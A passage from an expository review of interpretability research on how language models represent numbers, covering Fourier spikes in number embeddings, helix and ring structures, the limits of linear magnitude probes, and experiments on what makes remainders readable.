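Studies usually test newer models on 1,000 numbers, which slightly favors periods 2, 5 and 10 because they divide 1,000 evenly. A pattern with period 7 would complete 142.9 cycles over this range, but the closest wave would still capture 97% of its height. The lack of a strong spike at 7 therefore comes from the models rather than the range.

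### A helix, a ribbon or a torus?

Kumar, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*, tested a plain helix, which has a constant radius, and other shapes in the same three models, GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They examined 108 quantities, such as the operands, the carry and the digits of the answer, at the "=" token in two-digit addition and multiplication, just before the models give the answer.

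For each quantity, they took the directions that separated its values and compared how probable six shapes made the data, with a penalty for unneeded flexibility. A shape had to make the data about 150 times more probable than a smooth curve with no period did. In 338 cases, one shape clearly beat all the others, and it was always a ribbon or a torus. The ribbon is a helix whose radius changes steadily with the number, and the torus combines two rings with different periods.

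Both results suggest that the generalized helix's fixed radii are a simplification, at least at the "=" token, but neither overturns the helix, which already combines several rings. This study didn't examine the number's own token, where Kantamneni and Tegmark got their patching results on single operands.

Kumar and colleagues also tested whether a shape found using one quantity actually represents a related quantity. In 23 × 17 = 391, the final 1 depends entirely on 3 × 7 = 21, so a ring for the answer's last digit might instead represent that product. They removed the directions of related quantities from the activations and fitted the shapes again. They called a shape inherited unless the evidence for it grew after the removal. By this rule, 81% of the 1,330 cases they could judge were inherited.

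The rule is strict because it counts a shape as inherited even if the removal changes nothing, and any quantity the model builds from others will tend to fail it. So the 81% is a reason to be careful about labeling a ring with the first quantity that fits it, but it doesn't mean that most rings are illusory.

### Do newer models have the same pattern?

The short-period spikes also appear in models from 2024 and 2025. Fu and colleagues found them at periods 2, 5 and 10 in DeepSeek-V3, Llama 4, Kimi-Linear and OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS.

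*Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* (Kadlčík, Štefánik et al., 2025) studied the Llama 3, Phi 4 and OLMo 2 families, which all have one token for every number from 0 to 999. Its probe matches an embedding against a combination of sine and cosine waves for each possible number. The probe was fitted on some numbers and tested on others, so it couldn't succeed by memorizing. It identified the exact number almost perfectly for most models, and scored zero on random vectors and shuffled embeddings.

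OLMo 2 32B was the exception, as its embeddings showed little regularity and their spectrum had many weak components instead of a few strong ones. It still got only 0.05% of additions wrong, fewer than any of the smaller OLMo 2 models. So a model can be very accurate at addition without a regular wave pattern in its embeddings. It might build the pattern in later layers. GPT-J partly does this in its first layer, since the fitted helix had a much larger effect after that layer than in the raw embeddings.

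Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, compared the number embeddings of eight models from the same three families. The 63 strongest Fourier components were the same in all eight models, while random tokens showed no such agreement. The researchers chose 63 because it was the largest cutoff that gave perfect agreement, so the exact number means little, but such a large overlap would be very unlikely by chance.

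Štefánik and colleagues then looked for the waves in later layers of six models, using numbers in ordinary text about topics such as medicine and cooking. Their probe fitted the period, height and starting point of each wave to the data, so they didn't have to choose the periods beforehand. In most cases it recovered more than 90% of the numbers, and nearly all the weak results came from the first and last layers. Probes fitted on artificial arithmetic prompts transferred poorly to ordinary text, so findings from the many studies that use only such prompts may not hold there. The researchers excluded models with more than 30 billion parameters, so their results don't show what happens in the later layers of OLMo 2 32B.

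Longer numbers usually span several tokens. Fu and colleagues probed the last token of numbers up to 999,999 in a middle layer of Llama 3 8B. On the same scale as before, the probes scored 99.1 for remainders after division by 10, 98.5 for 100 and 92.1 for 1,000, but −0.5 for 7. Decimal periods, including 1,000, therefore also appear where the model has to combine tokens.

The original measurement doesn't work on some newer models. Qwen3 splits numbers into single digits, so its embedding table has number entries only for 0 to 9. No last digit appears twice among those ten entries, so their spectrum can't reveal a pattern that repeats every ten numbers. The model can represent 27 as one number only in later layers, after it has read both digits.

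In *The Shape of Addition*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3-4B on sums of three ten-digit numbers. As the model produced each digit of the answer, its final-layer activations fell into ten clusters, one for each possible next digit. Within each cluster, they separated by whether the carry from the columns to the right was 0, 1 or 2. The results describe how the model represents one column of a written sum. To find the periods in its representation of a whole number, researchers would have to repeat the Fourier analysis on activations at the number's last digit, layer by layer.

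## What does a linear magnitude probe miss?

When a model stores a quantity on a circle, a linear magnitude probe can look half successful even though the model represents the quantity exactly. The probe can also score almost perfectly on a number stored as a line plus several circles without recovering its last digit. Two small calculations show both effects without using a language model.

### Months on a perfect circle

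Place the twelve months evenly around a circle, 30 degrees apart, with no noise. Then fit a linear probe by least squares to predict the month's number m, from 1 to 12, from the point's two coordinates. The best possible probe gives

reading = 6.5 + 3.86 · sin(30° · (m − 6.5))

| Month | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | 5.5 | 3.8 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 3.8 | 5.5 | 7.5 | 9.2 | 10.2 | 10.2 | 9.2 | 7.5 |

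A linear probe gives January the same reading as June, and December the same reading as July. Its readings explain 63% of the variance in the month numbers (R² = 0.63). Every month has an exact position in the representation, and a circular probe with T = 12 would read all of them without error, but someone who saw only the R² might conclude that the representation encodes only the approximate time of year.

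The probe fails because its output follows a single wave around a flat ring, while the month labels climb steadily from 1 to 12 and then drop by 11 at New Year. It also fails on other cycles. On a perfect weekday circle, numbered 1 to 7 from Monday, its R² is 0.66, and it predicts 3 for Monday and 5 for Sunday. On a perfect ring of last digits, it predicts 3.5 for 0 and 5.5 for 9.

*Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* found a similar problem in a real model, a Gemma model that splits numbers into single digits. It tested several kinds of probe on three-digit arithmetic. In the deeper layers, where the digits had a circular layout, some probes recovered the model's output accurately, but the linear ones did poorly.

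### A good score without the last digit

The failure is easier to overlook with whole numbers. Over the range 0 to 99, the number n has a correlation of −0.02 with cos(2πn/10) and −0.08 with sin(2πn/10). The numbers go around the T = 10 ring ten times over this range, so each place on the ring holds both small and large numbers. Even a noiseless ring could explain only 0.6% of the variance in n, so a probe fitted to minimize squared error can leave it out with almost no increase in that error.

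A probe can also have a high R² without capturing the last digit. If a probe predicts 44.5 for every number in the forties, 54.5 for every number in the fifties, and so on, its R² over the integers from 0 to 99 is 0.99, but its predictions, rounded to whole numbers, are right for only one number in ten.

For the number 47, a magnitude probe narrows the value to the seven integers from 44 to 50. A circular probe with T = 10 shows that the number ends in 7, which leaves ten candidates (7, 17, 27 and so on up to 97). The only number that fits both results is 47.

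The line can also be less precise when the ring gives the last digit. Identifying 47 from the line alone requires an error below 0.5, but an error below 5 is enough once the last digit is known. If the line's error is slightly above 5, the combined reading is 37 or 57, off by exactly 10.

### Reading the value along a line

In *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly*, Zhu, Dai and Sui (2024) gave LLaMA-2-7B, LLaMA-2-13B and Mistral 7B 9,000 addition questions, 1,000 for each number length from 2 to 10 digits. In each layer, they fitted a linear probe to predict the base-2 logarithm of a number from the activation at its last digit. They fitted the probes on 80% of the questions and tested them on a separate 10%.

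The linear probe's R² was high in every layer of all three models, but fewer than half of its predictions in any layer came within 1% of the true value.

A probe could get much of that R² just by counting digits, which would reach about 0.99 on this data if the numbers of each length are spread evenly. In the first layer of LLaMA-2-7B, the readings looked much like digit counts, with similar values for numbers of the same length. By layer 10 they were close to the true numbers, and in the late layers they became noisier again.

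As a control, Zhu and colleagues also had the probe predict a random number that was the same length as the numbers in the question but didn't appear in it. The probe did worse on this than on the real numbers, so the activations contain information about a number's value beyond its length.

Zhu and colleagues then compared the linear probes with small neural networks, which could have picked up curved patterns. The networks did no better, so they concluded that models encode values linearly or nearly so. This is weak evidence against circular representations, because both kinds of probe were trained to predict the number's logarithm. Changing 4,567 to 4,568 changes the base-2 logarithm by only 0.0003, so learning to read the last digit would barely reduce a network's error.

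*LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (Yuchi, Du and Eisner, 2026) reports a more accurate linear probe with the same limit. The models had to say which of two numbers was larger when one was in ordinary notation and the other in scientific notation, such as 580 and 5.7 × 10². In Mistral 7B, a linear probe for the logarithm reached an R² above 0.998, with a median error of 2.3%. But in all seven open models probed, which had 7 to 8 billion parameters, comparing the probe's two readings was no better than guessing when the numbers differed by less than about 15%.

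The fitted line also depended heavily on the notation and the type of text. A Mistral 7B probe fitted on ordinary decimals fell to an R² of 0.56 on scientific notation, and one fitted on scientific notation fell to 0.34 on decimals. A probe fitted and tested on numbers from scientific papers reached 0.51, with a median error of 19%. Yuchi and colleagues suggest that numbers play different roles in real papers and that the model may keep them in different subspaces.

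### Reading the digits around circles

Levy and Geva gave 5,000 sums of seven numbers to Llama 3 8B, and most of its wrong answers were off by an exact multiple of 10 or 100. Across sums of four to eight numbers, about 80% of the wrong answers had only one wrong digit. When the right answer is 833, for example, 633 or 823 is a more likely mistake than 831 or 834. GPT-4o made the same kind of mistake on longer sums. If a model held numbers as slightly noisy positions on a line, its wrong answers should cluster around the right one instead.

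GPT-J's errors on sums of two numbers below 100 look similar. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that its wrong numerical answers were 10 too low in 46% of cases and 10 too high in 28%.

Levy and Geva found similar evidence when they asked Llama 3 8B to pick the larger of two numbers that differed in a single digit. It was right 94% of the time when the units digit differed, 97% when the tens digit differed and 92% when the hundreds digit differed. If the model compared positions on a noisy number line, it should find 121 and 821 far easier to tell apart than 121 and 122.

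Their circular probes, one per digit, recovered 91% of numbers in full in Llama 3 8B and 92% in Mistral 7B, averaged over the layers from 3 on. The researchers fitted the probes on 1,800 numbers and tested them on 200 others. In Mistral's best layer, the probes recovered all 200.

The agreement is interesting because Mistral reads numbers digit by digit, while Llama's whole-number tokens don't separate the digits. Llama's probes, trained only on numerals, even transferred to some extent to numbers written as words. In layer 14, they correctly decoded 69% of the words from "zero" to "fifty".

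### Reading the whole number from waves

Kadlčík and colleagues asked for the exact number in one step. On the embeddings of 0 to 999 in the Llama 3, Phi 4 and OLMo 2 families, they compared their wave probe with three others:

- a straight line, rounded to the nearest whole number
- a line for the logarithm of the number, converted back and rounded

- a classifier built from the number's binary digits

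An embedding table has only one vector for each number, so an ordinary classifier with one output per number could never predict a number left out of its fitting set. The wave probe instead uses a fixed table that lists the values of many sine and cosine waves at each number from 0 to 999. It learns one map that reduces the embedding to 100 values and another that reduces each row of the table to 100 values. It then predicts the number whose reduced row best matches the reduced embedding. A number missing from the fitting set still has a row in the table, so the probe can predict it.

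The researchers split the numbers into 20 groups and tested the probes on each group after fitting them on the other 19. The wave probe consistently beat the other three and was nearly perfect for most models.

For its predictions to round to the right number about two-thirds of the time, a linear probe needs a typical error of 0.5 over a range of 1,000, which corresponds to an R² of 0.999997. A linear probe could therefore estimate size very well and still do much worse in this comparison.

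Štefánik and colleagues also compared the probes in later layers, and the wave probes again did better than the earlier types, so their advantage isn't limited to the embedding table.

### How far do these results conflict?

Kadlčík and colleagues say their result contradicts the claim that models encode numbers linearly, but the two studies mostly measured different things. The study behind the linear claim tested whether a probe could recover the approximate size of numbers with up to ten digits, while Kadlčík and colleagues tested whether a probe could identify the exact number among a thousand. One activation can encode both, and according to the helix fit, GPT-J's activations do.

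Some of the best evidence that models use digits comes from the paper that argues for a linear representation of value. In Mistral 7B, Zhu and colleagues could read the value of the digits so far at each position in a number, so the activation at the "3" in 1234 gave 123. They then replaced the activation at a single digit with the one from the same place in 9999. For 5678 + 1234, which is 6912, replacing the activation at the 7 gave 6932, the right answer to 5698 + 1234. The probe reads 999 at the position the inserted activation came from, but the model took only a 9 in the tens place from it. The model seems to have used the digit at these positions, even though the value was readable there.

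Researchers disagree about whether size matters as well. Levy and Geva present the digit code as an alternative to a code for the value, but they acknowledge that models may have several redundant representations of a number. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini answered over 92% of Yuchi and colleagues' comparison questions correctly and erred most often when the two numbers were close, which suggests that size plays some part. When the digits don't line up, as with 5.7 × 10² and 580, a rough estimate of size may be the easiest thing for a model to use.

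*Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* measures distances between activations in Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. Differences in the logarithm of the number explained 55 to 63% of the variation in these distances, and differences in digit count explained 8 to 15%. The paper concludes that the activations do reflect digit structure, but less than they reflect magnitude.

This result is little evidence about rings, because it concerns how many digits a number has, not which digits they are. The test used 26 numbers, and every one above 15 ended in 0, so a ring for the last digit could hardly have appeared. The paper planned a separate search for periodic patterns only if the smooth scales fitted badly, which they didn't. As the calculation for 0 to 99 shows, a smooth scale can fit very well and still leave out the last digit entirely.

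### Adding with the line alone

A model that represents numbers accurately along a line might not need circular representations to add. Kantamneni and Tegmark tested how well addition would work using only the line in GPT-J. They took the activations for 0 to 99 after the first layer, kept the first 50 principal components and fitted a line to them, with an R² of 0.997. They then added the positions of two numbers on the line and checked whether the result was closer to the position of the correct sum than to that of any other number.

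For sums below 100, this method got fewer than 20% right, while GPT-J itself got more than 80%.

The low score is about what one should expect. With an R² of 0.997 over 0 to 99, the typical error is 1.6. Adding two numbers with independent errors of that size gives a typical error of 2.2, so the result is within 0.5 of the correct sum, and rounds to it, only about 18% of the time. To get 95% of the sums right, the linear fit would need an R² of about 0.99996.

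Kantamneni and Tegmark suggest that rings act as a kind of error-correcting code, and they compare this with people adding digit by digit instead of using a slide rule. They call the test preliminary. They examined one line in one layer, so GPT-J may have a more precise line elsewhere. The test also can't show that the model adds with its rings, only that rings would be useful.

### A straight reading from a sum of waves

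A magnitude probe can also work well when the model does not store the quantity along a straight line. A linear probe can take a weighted sum of several readings, and a weighted sum of waves can come very close to a straight line.

The months show how. Start with the perfect circle, where the R² was 0.63, and give the representation a second ring that turns twice a year, a third that turns three times, and so on. The probe may now combine all of them:

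| Fastest wave, in cycles per year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R² of the best linear probe | 0.63 | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

In the last column, the magnitude probe is perfect even though the representation contains no straight line. The months still form a cycle, with December as close to January as June is to July.

Karkada and colleagues prove a general version of this. If the waves get weaker as they get faster, as they do in the theory that explains the month circle, a linear probe can recover the position from the leading principal components. The remaining error comes from the faster waves those components leave out, so it shrinks as more are included. For a one-dimensional quantity, the unexplained share of the variance is roughly inversely proportional to the number of components.

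A linear probe fits sequences that don't wrap around even more easily. By the paper's formula, if the association between years fades over half the range (σ = 1, as before), the slowest wave alone gives an R² of 0.95. But the wave turns back near both ends instead of continuing in a straight line. If the years run from 1700 to 2020, it peaks around 1984 and then falls, so the probe gives 2020 the same reading as 1948. Adding the third component, the next wave of the same kind, raises the R² to 0.99.

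To test this on real data, the researchers used word embeddings computed from Wikipedia for the years 1900 to 2020. In each of 100 trials, they fitted a linear probe on 60 randomly chosen years and tested it on 60 others, with an increasing number of principal components. The error on the fitting years fell at about the predicted rate. With 60 components, the same as the number of fitting years, that error fell to zero and the error on the unseen years rose sharply.

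Karkada and colleagues offer this as an explanation for Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark's earlier finding that linear probes can read historical dates and geographical coordinates from language models. The probes do recover the year, and later layers could read it in the same way. But we can't infer the shape of the representation from the probes' success. Finding the shape requires looking at the components separately, for instance by checking whether each one rises steadily with the year or goes up and down.

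### What a periodic probe has to show

Circular and wave probes can mislead too, and some of the ways are the same.

As with the seven weekdays, a good fit is weak evidence of a linear representation when a probe has more weights than training examples. The magnitude probe in *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* had 4,096 weights for 26 numbers and reached an R² of exactly 1.0 in every layer, so R² couldn't help to choose a layer. Only accuracy on numbers left out of training is strong evidence. Testing on new sentences about the same numbers isn't enough, because 47 may have nearly the same activation in a new sentence as in a training sentence.

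Holding out random numbers does not fully test whether the model represents numbers on a ring. If the probe is fitted on 17, 27 and 37, it can place 47 by its last digit even if the model gives each last digit its own arbitrary vector. A stricter test for a ring with T = 10 would hold out every number that ends in 7 and check whether the probe places them between the 6s and the 8s.

We can apply the same idea to weekdays by fitting the circular probe on six days and checking where it places the seventh. If the days were seven unrelated vectors, all equally far apart, the least-squares solution with the smallest weights would put the missing day near the center of the circle, slightly toward the side opposite its correct position. If the days instead lay on a flat ring, the probe would put the missing day in its correct position.

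A probe should fail when the order of the numbers is shuffled, as the wave probe and the helix fit did. Failure on real data can also be informative. Fu and colleagues trained two models on addition, then fitted circular probes to their embeddings to predict a number's last digit. On unseen numbers, the probe was 84% accurate for the model trained on nine-digit sums and 11% accurate for the model trained on three-digit sums, where guessing gives 10%.

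Shuffling destroys every kind of order, though, so any smooth arrangement will beat it, including a plain line.

A sine with period 100 correlates with a straight line over the numbers 0 to 99, so a model that stores only size would seem to have one of the two coordinates of a circle with period 100. A test for a long period therefore has to compare its fit with that of a straight line, as well as with those of neighboring periods.

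When a probe tests for a short period, the main alternative explanations are representations whose periods divide it. If a model has a ring with T = 5 but none with T = 10 or T = 2, a probe for the last digit can still narrow it down to two candidates, such as 2 and 7.

Levy and Geva repeated their digit probes in every base from 2 to 14, as well as in bases 1,000 and 2,000. Accuracy stayed below 20% for most of the other bases, compared with more than 90% for base 10. Base 5 did relatively well, but still much worse than base 10.

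To test whether Llama 3 8B uses the digit circles, Levy and Geva gave it prompts such as "375+0=", which it normally answers by repeating the number. In layer 3, they moved one digit to the opposite side of its circle, which adds 5 modulo 10. Doing this to the tens digit of 375 should therefore produce 325.

The model gave exactly the intended number 15% of the time for the hundreds, 10% for the tens and 15% for the units. In about half the cases the answer was close, for example with the correct digit changed but off by one. Moving the activation along a linear probe's direction toward a target number succeeded less than 1% of the time, and swapping in a random number would succeed 0.1% of the time. Editing the digit circles therefore changed the output far more precisely than moving along the line, but most attempts still missed the exact number. The researchers also had to multiply the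 inserted component by 19, the largest factor at which the model still answered with a number, so the edited activations may have been quite unlike normal ones. They suggest that the model may have other representations of the number, or may have passed on some of the information before layer 3.

Kadlčík and colleagues adjusted the embeddings of the numbers that their probe got wrong, which in the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3 model were only 0, 4, 977 and 999. They kept the probe frozen and changed the four embeddings until it decoded them correctly, which brought them into line with the wave pattern of the others. The error rate on additions involving these numbers fell from 17.6% to 13.0%, and on multiplications from 8.5% to 7.7%. With only four numbers this is close to an anecdote, as the researchers say, but errors fell on both operations without any other training.

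A broad definition of success also limits what an intervention can show. Zhu and colleagues steered Mistral 7B along their magnitude probe's direction in six consecutive layers and counted any increase in the model's answer as a success. The best choice of layers succeeded 73% of the time, well above the baselines. In one example, the answer to 2936 + 3519 rose from 6455 to 12515. This shows that the direction influences size, but many other ways of encoding numbers would pass the same test. A test of the T = 10 ring can be much more specific. If a researcher rotates 47's position on the ring forward by 36 degrees, the model should treat the number as 48 and change its answer to 47 + 20 from 67 to 68.

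## Does a periodic pattern in number embeddings carry usable information?

A Fourier spike at period 10 shows that numbers with different last digits have different embeddings on average. But a layer that uses the last digit of 47 has only the embedding of 47, not the average over a hundred numbers that end in 7. Fu and colleagues proved that a spike doesn't guarantee a readable remainder, and they trained small models under controlled conditions to find out what makes remainders readable.

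### Class averages and single numbers

Take the numbers from 0 to N − 1, a period T that divides N, and an embedding e(n) for each number. Write μ_r for the average embedding of the numbers that leave remainder r, and μ for the average of all embeddings. A wave with period T, or one of its harmonics, has the same value at every number in a residue class, so its coefficient depends only on the class averages. The total power at period T and its harmonics is therefore

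Φ_T = Σ ‖F(ℓN/T)‖² = (N/T) · Σ ‖μ_r − μ‖²

where ℓ runs from 1 to T − 1 in the first sum and r from 0 to T − 1 in the second. Theorem 1 has two parts:

- If Φ_T = 0, no linear probe can classify numbers by remainder better than chance.
- For any T ≥ 2, any C > 0 and any ε > 0, there are embeddings with Φ_T > C for which no linear classifier with T classes is more than 1/T + ε accurate.

The first part holds for the logistic regression probes that Fu and colleagues use, but not for every linear classifier, because its proof covers only probes that rely on differences between class averages. Suppose the numbers 0 to 5 have one-entry embeddings, with 0 and 2 at −1, 4 at 2, and the odd numbers at 0. The even and odd numbers both average 0, so Φ_2 = 0, yet a cut at −0.5 correctly classifies five of the six as even or odd. Logistic regression would not produce this cut, because its best fit has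 zero weights when equally large classes have the same average.

### Strong power, mixed-up classes

To prove the second part, Fu and colleagues construct a one-entry embedding:

e(n) = A · r + B · m

Here r is the remainder and m is the number of complete blocks of T numbers below n, so 47 has r = 7 and m = 4 when T = 10. A sets the distance between classes, and B sets the spread within each class. The term B · m raises every class average by the same amount, so it doesn't change the differences between them. The power is Φ_T = N · A² · (T² − 1)/12 for any B.

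With A = 5, T = 10 and N = 1,000, some numbers land here:

| n | B = 0.03 | B = 31 | B = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 35 | 35 | 35 |
| 8 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 17 | 35.03 | 66 | 85 |
| 18 | 40.03 | 71 | 90 |
| 997 | 37.97 | 3,104 | 4,985 |

When B is 0.03, every number ending in 7 lies between 35 and 38 and every number ending in 8 lies between 40 and 43, so nine cuts along the line separate the ten last digits. When B is 50, the last digits run from 0 to 9 repeatedly along the line. A linear classifier with ten classes can only divide the line into ten stretches, and a long stretch contains every last digit about equally often, so its accuracy can't exceed 10.9%. Φ_10 is still 206,250 in all three columns.

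This construction shows that power alone doesn't determine whether a probe will work, but it is a poor model of a spike because larger values of B also add power at the neighboring periods. At B = 31, the power at period 10 is only about 2.6 times that of its neighbors. At B = 50, the embedding is the straight line 5n, and no peak is left.

For a more realistic case with noise, suppose one entry of the embedding follows a cosine with period 10 and height 0.3, plus a random deviation for each number with a standard deviation of 1. Over 1,000 numbers, the power at period 10 is more than 20 times the background, which is an obvious spike. But the best possible guess at a number's last digit from this entry is right about 12% of the time. The transform averages out the noise by pooling all 1,000 numbers, while a probe has to predict each last digit from a single noisy value.

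### Similar spikes from different networks

To see whether this happens in practice, Fu and colleagues trained several networks of about 300 million parameters on the same 10 billion tokens of educational web pages. They used Llama 3's tokenizer, so each number from 0 to 999 had one embedding. The networks included a transformer and two designs that process text through a running summary, the recent Gated DeltaNet and the much older LSTM. They then fitted linear probes to predict each number's remainder and tested the probes on numbers left out of the fitting.

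They report the results as Cohen's κ, which corrects for guessing:

κ = (accuracy − 1/T) / (1 − 1/T)

The score κ × 100 is 0 for a probe at chance accuracy and 100 for a perfect one, so scores for different periods are comparable. An accuracy of 55% gives a score of 10 when T = 2, where chance accuracy is 50%, but 50 when T = 10.

The transformer scored 96 at T = 2 and 85 at T = 10. The score of 85 means that its probe predicted the correct last digit for about 87% of unseen numbers. The Gated DeltaNet scored 95 and 78. The LSTM scored at chance for every period, although it had more power at period 10 than the transformer did.

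The LSTM and the transformer differ in how much their embeddings vary within each class. The ratio of the variance between class averages to the variance within classes depends on the direction in the embedding space, and its largest value was about a hundred times smaller in the LSTM than in the transformer. The LSTM's embeddings varied far more in some directions than in others, which obscured the periodic signal.

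A power spectrum can't reveal the problem because it adds up the power of all entries and so discards their directions. Fu and colleagues derive bounds on the effect of this loss. In the LSTM, within-class variance was 8,569 times larger in the most variable direction than in the least variable one. Because of this, knowing the power at period 10 and its harmonics still leaves the ratio uncertain by a factor of up to about 77,000.

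Raw counts of how often each number occurs in the training text have the same spikes, and probes were also at chance on them, though a single count per number gives a probe little information. The spikes in the counts are unsurprising, since people favor round numbers. *On Round Numbers* (2010) analyzed text in Dutch, English, German and French, and found that a number's frequency depends heavily on its size and roundness. It related roundness to three arithmetical properties, which it calls 10-ness, 2-ness and 5-ness. The spectrum of the LSTM's embeddings closely resembled that of the raw counts, so the embeddings may encode little about numbers beyond how common they are.

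### What the text has to contain

Fu and colleagues next kept the transformer fixed and altered what it could learn from the text. Every version still had the spikes. The probe scores at T = 10 were very different:

| Training condition | What the model can learn from | κ at T = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Original text | Everything | 85.4 |
| At most 8 numbers in view | Text and a few other numbers | 77.2 |
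| Windows of 64 tokens | Medium-length context | 72.0 |
| At most 2 numbers in view | Text and one other number | 53.0 |
| Windows of 8 tokens | Short context | 51.7 |
| Windows of 4 tokens | Very short context | 47.3 |
| One number in view | Text only | 45.0 |
| Windows of 2 tokens | One neighboring token | 40.3 |
| Numbers swapped between texts | Realistic runs of numbers in the wrong texts | 28.8 |
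| Every number drawn at random | How common each number is | About 0 |

The last two rows are the most informative. For the swap, the researchers replaced each text's numbers with a run of numbers from other documents, in their original order. The model could still learn which numbers tend to follow each other but not which words surround them, and the score fell by two thirds. Drawing each number at random according to its overall frequency removed both kinds of information. The spikes still appeared, so uneven number frequencies are enough to produce them.

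No single source of information accounts for the original score. Surrounding words alone give 45.0, and other numbers without the right words give 28.8. Word embeddings computed from the same text do worse than a transformer that never sees two numbers together, with Word2vec scoring 29.3 and a method based directly on co-occurrence counts scoring 27.1. Pair counts explain much of the circle of months but recover only part of the structure of numbers.

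A low score doesn't always mean that the information is missing. On the original text, the transformer's κ was 63.5 at T = 5 and 85.4 at T = 10, although a number's last digit determines its remainder after division by 5. Converting the T = 10 probe's answers to remainders after division by 5 would give a κ of at least 83. The T = 5 probe's task is harder because it must put 2 and 7 in one class, and these lie on opposite sides of a ring with T = 10.

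### Architecture and optimizer

The optimizer, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights during training, also affected the scores. At T = 10, the transformer scored 85.4 with the Muon optimizer and 72.1 with the more common AdamW. The Gated DeltaNet scored 77.8 with Muon and 69.7 with AdamW. Mamba-2, another recent network with a running summary, scored higher with AdamW (80.1) than with Muon (76.7). The spectra hardly changed between optimizers.

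An LSTM with 4 layers instead of 12 failed in the same way. But when Fu and colleagues added residual connections, so that each layer added its output to its input as in a transformer, the LSTM scored 85 at T = 2 and 39 at T = 10. The failure therefore had more to do with how the layers were stacked than with the LSTM design itself. The researchers trained the LSTM only with AdamW, and it had 232 million parameters to the transformer's 320 million, so the comparison isn't perfectly matched.

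In the transformer, the power at periods 2, 5 and 10 and the accuracy of the probes rose together smoothly throughout training. By contrast, small networks trained only on addition with remainders often go through a long period of memorization before their accuracy on new sums suddenly jumps, a pattern researchers call grokking.

### Learning from sums alone

Models can also learn usable remainder classes without training on ordinary text. Fu and colleagues trained transformers from random weights on addition problems alone. When the numbers had up to nine digits, models trained with either optimizer had sharp spikes in their spectrum, and probes identified remainders modulo 2, 5 and 10 almost perfectly. When every number and every sum was below 1,000, the probes stayed near chance, and the spectrum depended on the optimizer and the random starting weights. With AdamW, the model learned to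 add unseen pairs from one random start but never did from another.

The explanation is in the tokens. A nine-digit number takes three tokens of three digits each, so the model adds 123,456,789 and 111,222,333 in three groups. The last group is 789 + 333 = 1,122, of which the model writes 122 and carries 1. Each group obeys

c = (a + b + carry) mod 1000

so the model has to compute remainders after division by 1,000, and a pattern with that period contains the patterns for 2, 5 and 10. The models use one table both to look up input tokens and to score output tokens, which pushes this structure into the embeddings. With sums below 1,000, nothing ever wraps around. The model sees the same examples whether the rule is ordinary addition, addition modulo 1,000 or addition modulo 1,111, so nothing favors one period over another.

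This may be why Zhou and colleagues found no short-period spikes when they trained a GPT-2-XL-sized model from random weights on addition, since each number was a single token.

In another test, on six-digit sums, a model whose tokenizer split numbers into groups of three digits developed the usual spikes and classes, while a model whose tokenizer gave most numbers their own token developed neither. But the second tokenizer needs hundreds of thousands of number tokens, so each one also appears much less often in training.

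Wrap-around can't be the whole explanation, because every column of a base-16 sum also wraps around, yet the base-16 model learned no usable classes. The token explanation therefore works only together with the factorization explanation.

### Remainders for 3, 7 and 12

In the 300-million-parameter models, the probes for 3, 7 and 9 stayed near chance under every condition, and the transformer scored 34.9 for 4. Number embeddings of this kind therefore do not provide the period of 7 that weekdays have.

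The pretrained models that Fu and colleagues tested, from 124 million to 671 billion parameters, mostly show the same gap. Seven of the eight, all but DeepSeek-V3, score below 6 at T = 7, and some score well below zero. GPT-2 XL's −12.8 means that the probe was right only 3% of the time, when guessing would give 14%. A likely reason is that the numbers with the most similar embeddings differ by 1, 10 or 100, and these differences all change the remainder after division by 7, so a probe that classifies 47 by its similarity to 46, 37 and 147 will reliably pick a wrong class.

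Counting in months uses a number's remainder when divided by 12, which is determined by its remainders for 3 and 4. A probe can read both from Llama 3 8B's number embeddings, though less reliably for 4, so the embeddings contain most of the information needed to count in twelves. In smaller models such as GPT-2, the remainder for 3 is also missing.

### Rereading earlier spectra

Fu and colleagues argue that several earlier studies, including the one that first reported spikes in the spectra of pretrained models, inferred too much from them. The spikes alone did not justify concluding that the embeddings carry usable information, but that conclusion is right for GPT-2 XL, since a probe can read a number's last digit from its embedding almost perfectly. The studies of GPT-J, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B that used patching or probes did not rely on the spectrum alone.

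Fu and colleagues give no probe scores for the newer models Llama 4, Kimi-Linear and GPT-OSS, so it is unknown whether these models' embeddings separate the classes. The same goes for GloVe and FastText, two older sets of word embeddings that also have the spikes.

It is also unknown whether weekday and month circles can have the same defect. Fu and colleagues suggest testing this next. A class such as "all numbers ending in 7" has many members, but the class "Tuesday" has one word, so any spread within that class would have to come from different contexts. In Llama 3.1 8B, activations at day names in web text scatter widely, but the days separated clearly once Gupta and colleagues removed the shift that each context adds to all seven.

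Fu and colleagues offer one piece of evidence on the separate question of whether models benefit from readable remainders. They took the transformer trained on the original text and the one trained on randomly drawn numbers, then trained both further on six-digit and nine-digit addition. The first learned both tasks faster. But the randomly drawn numbers had removed everything text can teach about numbers, not only residue classes, so the experiment can't show which loss slowed the second model.

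### Building the circles in

Instead of hoping that training will produce usable circles, a designer can put them into the embeddings. Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *FoNE*, replaced every number in the input with a single number token and added a fixed code to its embedding. The code has one cosine and sine pair per digit, with periods 10, 100, 1,000 and so on for whole numbers, and 1, 0.1 and so on for decimals. For 4.17 it consists of three points:

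| Period | What is left of 4.17 | Angle |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.17 | 150.1° |
| 1 | 0.17 | 61.2° |
| 0.1 | 0.07 | 252° |

The last row gives the position of 7 on a ring of ten digits. Two entries of the embedding encode only this ring, and all numbers with the same final digit share one point on it, so the spread within a class that ruined the LSTM's embeddings cannot occur there. To produce a number, the model outputs one pair of values per digit, and a fixed rule picks the digit whose point best matches each pair.

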